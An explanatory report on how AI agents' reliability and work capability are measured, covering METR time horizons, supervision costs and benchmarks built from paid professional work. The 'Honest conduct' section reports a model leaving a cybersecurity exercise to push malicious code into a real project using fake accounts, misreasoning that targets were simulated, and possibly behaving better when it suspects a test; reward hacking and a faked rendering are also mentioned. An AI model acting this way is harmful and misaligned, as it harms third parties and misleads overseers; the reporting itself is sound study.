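METR's wider data show the same clustering. METR usually runs a model six times on each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Older models' results were clustered too. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a customer-service test in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and succeeded at all eight attempts on 25% of tasks. If it had had a 61% chance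 on every task, it would have succeeded at all eight attempts on only 2% of them.

This is mostly good news for employers. If an employer knows which third of the work an agent always does successfully, the agent can take over that third. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would need all its work checked.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and severity

A group at Princeton has tried to measure such things separately from the success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four dimensions:

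- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with a tool that fails, a changed data format or a reworded request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules and how severe the consequences are.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model did every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed data formats. They also asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

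Over those 24 months, reliability improved only a little, and on the assistant tasks hardly at all. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better on average, but on the assistant tasks they got no better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its manager can't tell from those reports which tasks to check.

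The finding on consistency is weaker than it sounds. For each task, the team takes the success rate p over five runs and scores (2p − 1)². Five successes score 1, and so do five failures. If a model used to fail a task every time and now completes it three times out of five, its score drops from 1 to 0.04, even though an employer would consider that an improvement. The consistency score also falls when an agent reaches the right result by different routes, which matters to an auditor but not to most managers. So models may have become more dependable than the trend suggests, and several newer generations have come out since the study. The results on rephrasing and confidence don't have this scoring problem.

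Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. The most recent models broke far fewer rules, and their most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms avoid a combined score and set a minimum for each measure before testing. This is closer to how employers judge staff, since punctuality does not make up for paying the wrong supplier.

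### What supervision costs

How reliable an agent has to be depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an agent does a task that would take a person four hours. The person spends half an hour reviewing the result and, if the agent has failed, does the whole task by hand. The expected human time is 0.5 + 4(1 − p) hours, where p is the agent's success rate. That is 2.66 hours at 46% success (a saving of a third), 1.3 hours at 80% and 0.54 hours at 99%. The agent saves time at any success rate above 12.5%, which helps to explain why people happily use tools that often fail.

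Reviewers miss some failures, however. Suppose they miss one in five, and each one missed later takes 20 hours to apologize for and correct. The table shows the expected human hours per task. The last column is for an employer who skips the review and lets every failure through.

| Agent's success rate | Review catches every failure | Review misses one failure in five | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
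| 46% | 2.66 | 4.39 | 10.80 |
| 80% | 1.30 | 1.94 | 4.00 |
| 99% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

At 46% reliability, the agent now takes more time than it saves. At 80%, it is a valuable assistant if someone reviews its work, but saves nothing otherwise. At 99%, review is the largest use of time, and the employer does better without it. Skipping review becomes the better choice at about 96%, where the agent in this example stops being a tool and starts to look like a colleague. If an overlooked failure wastes 400 hours, as a botched payroll might, that threshold rises to about 99.8%.

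The example is unfair to the agent because it assumes that the person never makes a mistake. But it also doesn't account for reviewers tending to read less carefully when they see good work week after week, so the share of failures they miss may rise as the agent improves.

### Honest conduct

Reviewers also miss more if the agent's own account of its work is wrong. A success rate does not show how the agent got its results, and an employee who meets every target by forging signatures is not reliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines a case of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. During a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure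 its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary office work, but the follow-up experiments are relevant to any employer. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the situation in a simulation and added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone, but it still attacked when they let it carry on with the task. In three of 25 replays, it attacked even though the summary of its earlier work included an explicit instruction not to.

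The model often claimed in its reasoning, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. A supervisor who relied on that reasoning could have concluded that nothing was wrong. Five of the six other models in the replays also often attacked after saying, when asked, that the attack would hurt real people. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5, and the researchers suspect this was partly because it more often noticed that it might be in a test.

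## Tests of how long a task AI can complete

The 50% time horizon is one of the most quoted measures of AI progress. It is the length of task that an AI agent has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR introduced it in March 2025, and by May 2026 its estimate for the best model it had tested was over 16 hours. People often misread this figure as how long the agent can work alone, but when an agent succeeds at a task, it is usually several times faster than the person.

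### From tasks to a horizon

METR's current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. A task might be to give a fact anyone could look up, write a working function or train an image classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

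For METR, a task counts as long only if it can't be split into short, independent tasks. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

METR times paid professionals doing the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have an average of about five years' relevant experience, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For the 29% of tasks that were too hard or too expensive to time this way, METR uses an expert's estimate.

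Each model then attempts every task, usually six times. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and change the score if necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success, p, on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Computer software finds the values of h and β that best match the results for each model. Rearranging the formula gives the length of task for any success rate:

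p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a success rate of 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the answer is h. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 to 17 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Taking 16.5 hours (990 minutes) for the first and 186 minutes for the second, (1/4)^(1/β) is 186/990, or 0.19, which makes β about 0.83. The same curve then gives these horizons:

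| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | about 70 minutes |
| 95% | about 28 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon, so the last row is much less trustworthy than the first two. If that row is right, an employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 could hand over only four-minute tasks. Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of the method, wrote in a list of its limitations for METR (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, while METR has 228 in total. He also noted that if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

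The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the results at the top and the bottom independently. A model that gets better at very long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon, because the whole curve tilts. Still, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. Knowing that pace would be useful even if nobody can say whether the 99% horizon is one minute or twenty minutes.

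### Growth since 2019

METR's first results, from March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since GPT-2 in 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of individual models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.7 months on average.

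Part of this apparent speed comes from a change in the tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell, by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

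| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused its original estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. A projection therefore depends more on which years are used to fit the trend than on any detail of the curve.

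In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting it shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

By then a bigger problem was that the best models had nearly saturated the test set, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Mythos Preview's figure is right at that limit.

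### How much the numbers could be wrong

METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and attempts and fitting the curve again each time. The interval is wide because the result depends heavily on which long tasks are in the sample. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. The ranking of models is a little more certain than their individual horizons, since a sample with unusually easy tasks raises all of their horizons, but Kwa sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

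Alexander Barry of METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. Such failures are almost impossible under the standard curve, so the fit becomes shallower to allow for them. In one experiment, Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

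Other curves that fit the data about as well lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. This is good news for employers, because 80% is closer than 50% to the success rates that matter at work, and METR's estimates of the 80% horizon may be too low.

A handful of tasks can also change the result. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine learning problems in which the agent has to make something run faster or score higher, which Claude Opus 4.6 does especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them.

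The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some of the longest recorded times will therefore be long only because somebody was slow or an expert guessed too high. Allowing for that might cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though Barry puts little weight on the exact figures.

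Correcting for people who failed has the opposite effect. METR's times come only from successful attempts, so a task that one person completes in two hours and another gives up on after six counts as a two-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR had left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Both corrections are plausible, and together they make a figure such as "12 hours" uncertain even if the tasks are realistic.

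The growth rate is much more certain. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If METR's people had all been twice as fast, every task length and every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate is wrong only if the error changes with the length of the task. That could have happened if, for example, METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

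A related weakness is that METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Kwa thinks errors in these times hardly affect the trend since 2019, because the lengths span a factor of about 10,000. A METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, pointed out that they could still distort the estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Whether an hour is always the same

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned the use of human time as the unit of measurement. To fit its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then fitted the relationship between difficulty and human time without that assumption.

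The curve relating task length to difficulty for AI is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes two or three minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The paper's curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, on all 12 measures tried.

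This criticism mostly concerns old models. The estimates that change a lot are between two and 15 minutes, from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours, the points fell almost exactly on METR's. The chart seems to be a good record of ability at this kind of task, even where the axis label is misleading.

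The consequences are more serious for tasks beyond the present limit of 30 hours, where the relationship between a task's length and its difficulty may not stay linear. A 200-hour task might be only slightly harder for an AI system than a 30-hour one, if most of the extra time goes on more of the same work, or it might need an ability that no shorter task requires. A smoothly rising chart would look the same in both cases.

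### What the tasks leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. One objection is that the human times come from a small, biased group of METR's peers. Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster, but says that consistency mattered most. That is a reasonable defence of the growth rate, but it only weakly supports any particular horizon.

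The other complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR has said so from the start, and its original paper lists how they differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgements. No other agents take part, either as partners or competitors. Few tasks require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize a single mistake.

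The people in the tests lack context as well, because they are seeing the task for the first time. A repair that a program's author could make in 20 minutes might take them two hours. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would not necessarily manage what an experienced employee at a company does in eight hours, because the employee works faster and relies on knowledge the agent hasn't been given.

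Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, although METR found similar exponential growth when it applied its method outside software. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but for tasks that require operating a computer by sight they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models interpreted images poorly. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about seven to 18 minutes in visual computer use. These comparisons date from 2025, and the gap may have changed a lot since. Many remote jobs mix both kinds of work, and weakness in one can limit what a model gets done in the other.

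In some kinds of work, human time doesn't predict AI success well enough for a horizon to be very informative. METR found this with questions about videos. On SWE-Lancer, a test in which each coding task has a price, OpenAI found that models did no worse on the expensive tasks, which presumably take people longer. Kwa still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

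Tests made of automatically scored tasks tend to show models at their best, because AI companies train their models on the same kind of task. Better task design may not solve this problem. To avoid it, Kwa says, METR would have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do. When METR had people review the finished work of early agents instead, performance dropped substantially. Early agents also did worse on the messier tasks in the original set.

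Longer tasks would answer part of Witkin's criticism, but they are hard to make. Collecting even the incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years, and few tasks that take a person more than 16 hours are self-contained. METR and Epoch AI tried one solution in MirrorCode, a set of tasks that require an agent to reproduce an existing program. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. That is far beyond the model's measured horizon, probably because the task is so clean. An existing program is about as complete a specification as anyone could write. The best models had partly saturated MirrorCode while its makers were still developing it.

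### The November 2026 update and its judgment tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements by Kinniment and colleagues, who concentrated on abilities that matter for automating AI research and development. They added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set, as well as more open-ended ones. On tasks with checkable answers, the horizon kept growing exponentially, doubling every 3.6 months, with no sign of the slowdown that some critics expected. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the two recent estimates from Time Horizon 1.1. Growth at that rate multiplies the horizon by ten each year.

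The results on open-ended tasks were very different. In one task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers rated none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This is closer to a test of a job than anything in the older set, because METR's researchers design evaluations for a living. The people rating the proposals were in effect deciding whether they would want them from a colleague. A useful proposal has to measure something that matters and that existing tests miss, and a small organisation has to be able to afford to run it, so an agent can write excellent code and still propose an evaluation that nobody needs. The result is limited because the raters were few and all worked at one organisation. A score of zero is also less damning if the same raters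 would turn down many proposals from people.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such arguments can't be checked against an answer key or by running a program, so the task tests whether a model can tell good reasoning from bad, much as a manager does when choosing between two plausible plans. A model that misjudges arguments would be a poor replacement for human reviewers in supervising other models on this kind of work.

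Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and one of the researchers who divided reliability into four dimensions, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Two tasks are too few to show how far judgment lags behind coding, or whether it is catching up. METR would have to repeat the tasks with several generations of models to show that, as it did for the time horizon. But both results fit what one would expect from training on checkable tasks.

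### What the agents cost

An agent that needed enormous amounts of computing to match a person would be of little use to most employers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the AI's cost stayed near 3% of the human cost on METR's tasks as the horizons grew, so longer horizons have not come simply from spending more on each hour's worth of work. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, a 16-hour task would cost $1,600 for the programmer and about $48 for an agent.

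At those prices, an hour of a programmer's time to check the result costs twice as much as the agent's whole attempt, so the saving from delegating depends almost entirely on how long people spend checking and repairing the work.

### Long tasks and whole jobs

A 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model has taken over two days of an employee's week. Kwa points out that doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work an agent can do. The agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

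A time horizon doesn't include the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking and repairing an agent's work, all of which must be recorded to find out how much time the agent saves. Company records give an idea of the difference between an agent's horizon and its usefulness at work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents there completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, months after METR had measured a 50% horizon of around 16 hours on its own tasks.

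The horizon also becomes harder to interpret as it grows. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. The AI system might be able to replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gave it the usual feedback, or it might be able to do the person's job with no manager. METR's tasks cannot distinguish these abilities because none involves an exchange with a person over several turns. Each task also needs only one person, while most projects that last months require people to work together.

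These tests leave out some of what an employer expects from a colleague. Each attempt starts from scratch, so the tests can't show whether an agent learns from one attempt to the next. METR writes the instructions to be clear, and the agent has nobody to ask if they aren't. The agent also doesn't have to decide whether a task is worth doing. Within a task, it does have to plan, remember what it has tried and recover from errors, and the growth in time horizons is strong evidence that agents have become much better at all three. A company with many well-defined software tasks can use that improvement immediately, but one that wants to fill a job also needs to know how well agents do its staff's work as clients and managers actually request it.

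## Tests built from paid professional work

METR designs most of its tasks so that a program can score them, which rules out much paid work. Several groups have instead collected projects that clients paid for, or had professionals write tasks based on their own jobs. The best scores on these tests range from 3% to more than 75%.

### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They kept fewer than half of these samples and added some work from elsewhere, for a total of 240 projects worth about $144,000 altogether. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music, video games and data analysis. A project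 took the professional 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

The selection makes the test easier for AI in some ways and harder in others. The researchers left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects.

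Three people compare each AI submission with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority judges the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in the first round, but this is weak evidence of reliable grading because almost every submission failed. Two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. The team's own checks are more reassuring. Its members rechecked every success, and when they regraded submissions for 50 random projects, they found no good work that graders had rejected.

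In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. They were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the money on offer. By February 2026 the best rate was only about 4%. In July, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the figure first published, 16.1%.) The 15.8% represents 38 of 240 projects, a small enough sample that the rate on a much larger set of similar projects could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists no model newer than Fable 5, so the strongest current systems may do considerably better.

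Part of the increase came from a better harness. In 2025 the team's own computer-use agent had one hour per project by default. By July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 6.3% and 8.3% in July with a similar setup, so the harness does not explain Fable 5's lead. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run.

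### One project from brief to verdict

One of the projects is to redesign a bathroom and plan the furniture for the rest of an apartment. The client supplied a scanned floor plan in metric units, photographs of the bathroom and some additional measurements. The brief required:

- three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, a board of materials and a 3D model
- six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches
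- lighting, electrical, flooring and toilet installation plans for the best layout
- a clean, accurate tracing of the original floor plan in a computer-aided design (CAD) format.

The professional reported spending 22 hours on it. The pieces have to be consistent, because a misplaced wall on the traced plan will also make the furniture layouts wrong.

In July the Center for AI Safety compared three AI models' attempts. The newer models drew more accurate floor plans and built more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5's were the best. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who saw only the picture might have approved the design.

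The Center for AI Safety judged that even Fable 5's version was not good enough for a client to accept as finished work, so it added nothing to the automation rate. An interior designer might still have saved hours by starting from Fable 5's floor plan. The index has a second measure, based on comparisons between models, that captures such partial progress.

### Office tasks written by professionals

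OpenAI's GDPval tests work that is more typical of office jobs than 3D modelling is. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations with a lot of digital work. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, and each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and has to prepare a quote for a customer, using a price list and international standards that it must find online.

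In the original version, human experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, for a combined score of 74%.

Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA. When Brand and Burnham reviewed it, an AI model graded AI submissions by comparing them only with each other. The results are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5, more than 100 points above Fable 5. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. These ratings don't show how often a top model would match a professional, even if it beats older models nearly every time.

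APEX-Agents has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each task takes an expert about two hours. The agent has to find what it needs among mostly irrelevant files. In one task, it must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under EU law, using a folder that also contains another client's documents and other countries' privacy laws. An AI model then checks the answer against a list of facts.

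Scores on this test have risen quickly. When the training-data company Mercor launched it in January 2026, the best model scored 24%, according to Geo.tv's *AI still unprepared to replace humans in office settings, study finds* (2026). By February the best score was 30%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, at 75.5%. Mercor has since released a new version of the tasks, so the first and last figures are not strictly comparable.

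The tasks are also public, so developers could train on them. Mercor's results on BrowseComp, a web research test, give some idea of how much making a test public can inflate scores. Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% on the original and 73.0% on a version that Mercor extended with new questions, while GPT-6 Luna's score fell from 83.3% to 47.2%. The new questions may be harder, which would explain at least part of these drops.

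AA-Briefcase comes closest to reproducing the clutter of a real office. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four projects, each lasting several weeks, with a total of 91 tasks and nearly 2,000 files. The files contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some contradict each other. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months developing the tasks, which include producing financial models and board presentations.

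Each task has a list of pass-or-fail checks, some for requirements that appear only in the files. At launch in June 2026, Fable 5 had the highest overall pass rate but passed every check on only 3% of tasks, about three of 91. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. In December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the ratings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Those ratings compare models with each other and don't show how many tasks the newer models complete in full.

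### Mergeable code and everyday text tasks

FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, checks whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. The test covers only part of a maintainer's job, since somebody has already decided which change the project needs.

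The MIT-led study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a very broad range of everyday work, using more than 6,000 text tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of the results. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97% on most text tasks by 2030.

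The projection is for work of "minimally sufficient quality" and covers only tasks that a language model could address in text, so even 97% would not mean that AI could do 97% of most jobs. The researchers also concluded that AI improves steadily across many tasks and seldom jumps ahead on a few. Their data predate the models that did so well on APEX-Agents, so the pace may have changed.

### Why the scores are so far apart

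| Test | What the agent produces | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Spreadsheets, presentations, memos | Passing every check | 3% (June 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 3D models, drawings, video, audio and other files | A reasonable client would accept it | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to software | A maintainer would merge it | 49.1% (November 2026) |
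| MIT study | Text | Experienced workers find it good enough | Above 70% (third quarter of 2025) |
| GDPval, human-graded | Mostly office documents | Experts prefer it to a professional's or call it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Mostly short text answers | It contains the required facts | 75.5% (September 2026) |

These scores are compatible because they measure success at different things. The scoring rule alone can make a large difference, as it does for GPT-5.4 on a test called BankerToolBench. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that 172 current and former bankers wrote the test's 100 tasks, with an average of 150 criteria for each. GPT-5.4 met slightly more than half of the criteria. About 16% of its outputs were good enough to be a useful starting point, 2% met every critical criterion, and none was ready to send to a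 client.

A strict rule can also hide how close a model has come. A model with an independent 98% chance of meeting each of 150 criteria would meet them all only about 5% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figure would be higher, but a model could still narrowly fail most tasks. On a Remote Labor Index project to change the stone in an engagement ring, Fable 5's design looked much better than earlier models' designs but had crude prongs.

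The type of file matters because an agent has to see a mistake before it can fix it. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that agents often could not check their visual work. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes, and 18% of submissions had corrupted files. On AA-Briefcase, the models that produced the best-looking documents inspected them most often. Fable 5 looked at its output 21 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely looked. Tests that ask for text answers mostly avoid this problem.

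A score also depends on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. For instance, the judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D model to notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, and AI agents are still poor at operating such software. The judge still ranked the models roughly correctly.

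AI grading seems to work better when there are specific facts to check. On BankerToolBench, the AI grader agreed with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, slightly more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other. Human graders can also make mistakes. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how GDPval's experts compare submissions, and that the experts may give too much weight to polish.

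Models also do worse when they have to gather information from many places. On AA-Briefcase, the stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent the relevant files and little else. Irrelevant files alone may not be a serious obstacle, since the latest models do well on APEX-Agents, which includes plenty of them.

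In the July results for the Remote Labor Index, models did as well on projects that had taken professionals many hours as on shorter ones, or slightly better. They could finish some digital art in minutes but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. These results weaken Brand and Burnham's suggestion that the low scores were partly due to the index's long projects, although that explanation would fit METR's finding that longer software tasks are harder for AI. Few projects succeeded, so a modest effect of length could have gone undetected.

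Finally, test makers choose which work to include, and some look for work that is difficult for AI. Language models helped make the APEX-Agents tasks harder. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect AI to earn the most money, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when GDPx launched in early November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was in the lead by the end of the month.

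Kan and colleagues call it a mistake to choose tasks by an industry's share of GDP. Their choice of industries makes sense for comparing the best models, but it would be a poor one for estimating how much office work AI can do, because many people work in the industries they left out. Researchers at UC Berkeley built another test, Agents' Last Exam, from working professionals' assignments. Agents completed about one in four of them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

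### Why high scores would not mean an automated profession

In a critique for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham argue that even near-perfect scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could replace a profession. In all three, the agent receives complete instructions, works alone and submits its results once. An employee has to find out what a client really wants, respond to feedback and keep the company's policies and strategy in mind. Brand and Burnham therefore expect systems that score highly to change office jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. People would produce less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

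This argument is weakest for freelancing, where clients often send a self-contained brief and wait for the result. Brand and Burnham acknowledge that the setup is more realistic there. But the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that depend on conversations with the client, so even a perfect score would not cover all freelance work. AA-Briefcase, which came out four months after their critique, partly addresses their objection by adding emails, meeting transcripts and conflicting documents.

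Epoch AI has since run a more direct test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. One research organisation cannot represent every employer, but this result is more relevant to hiring than another comparison between models.

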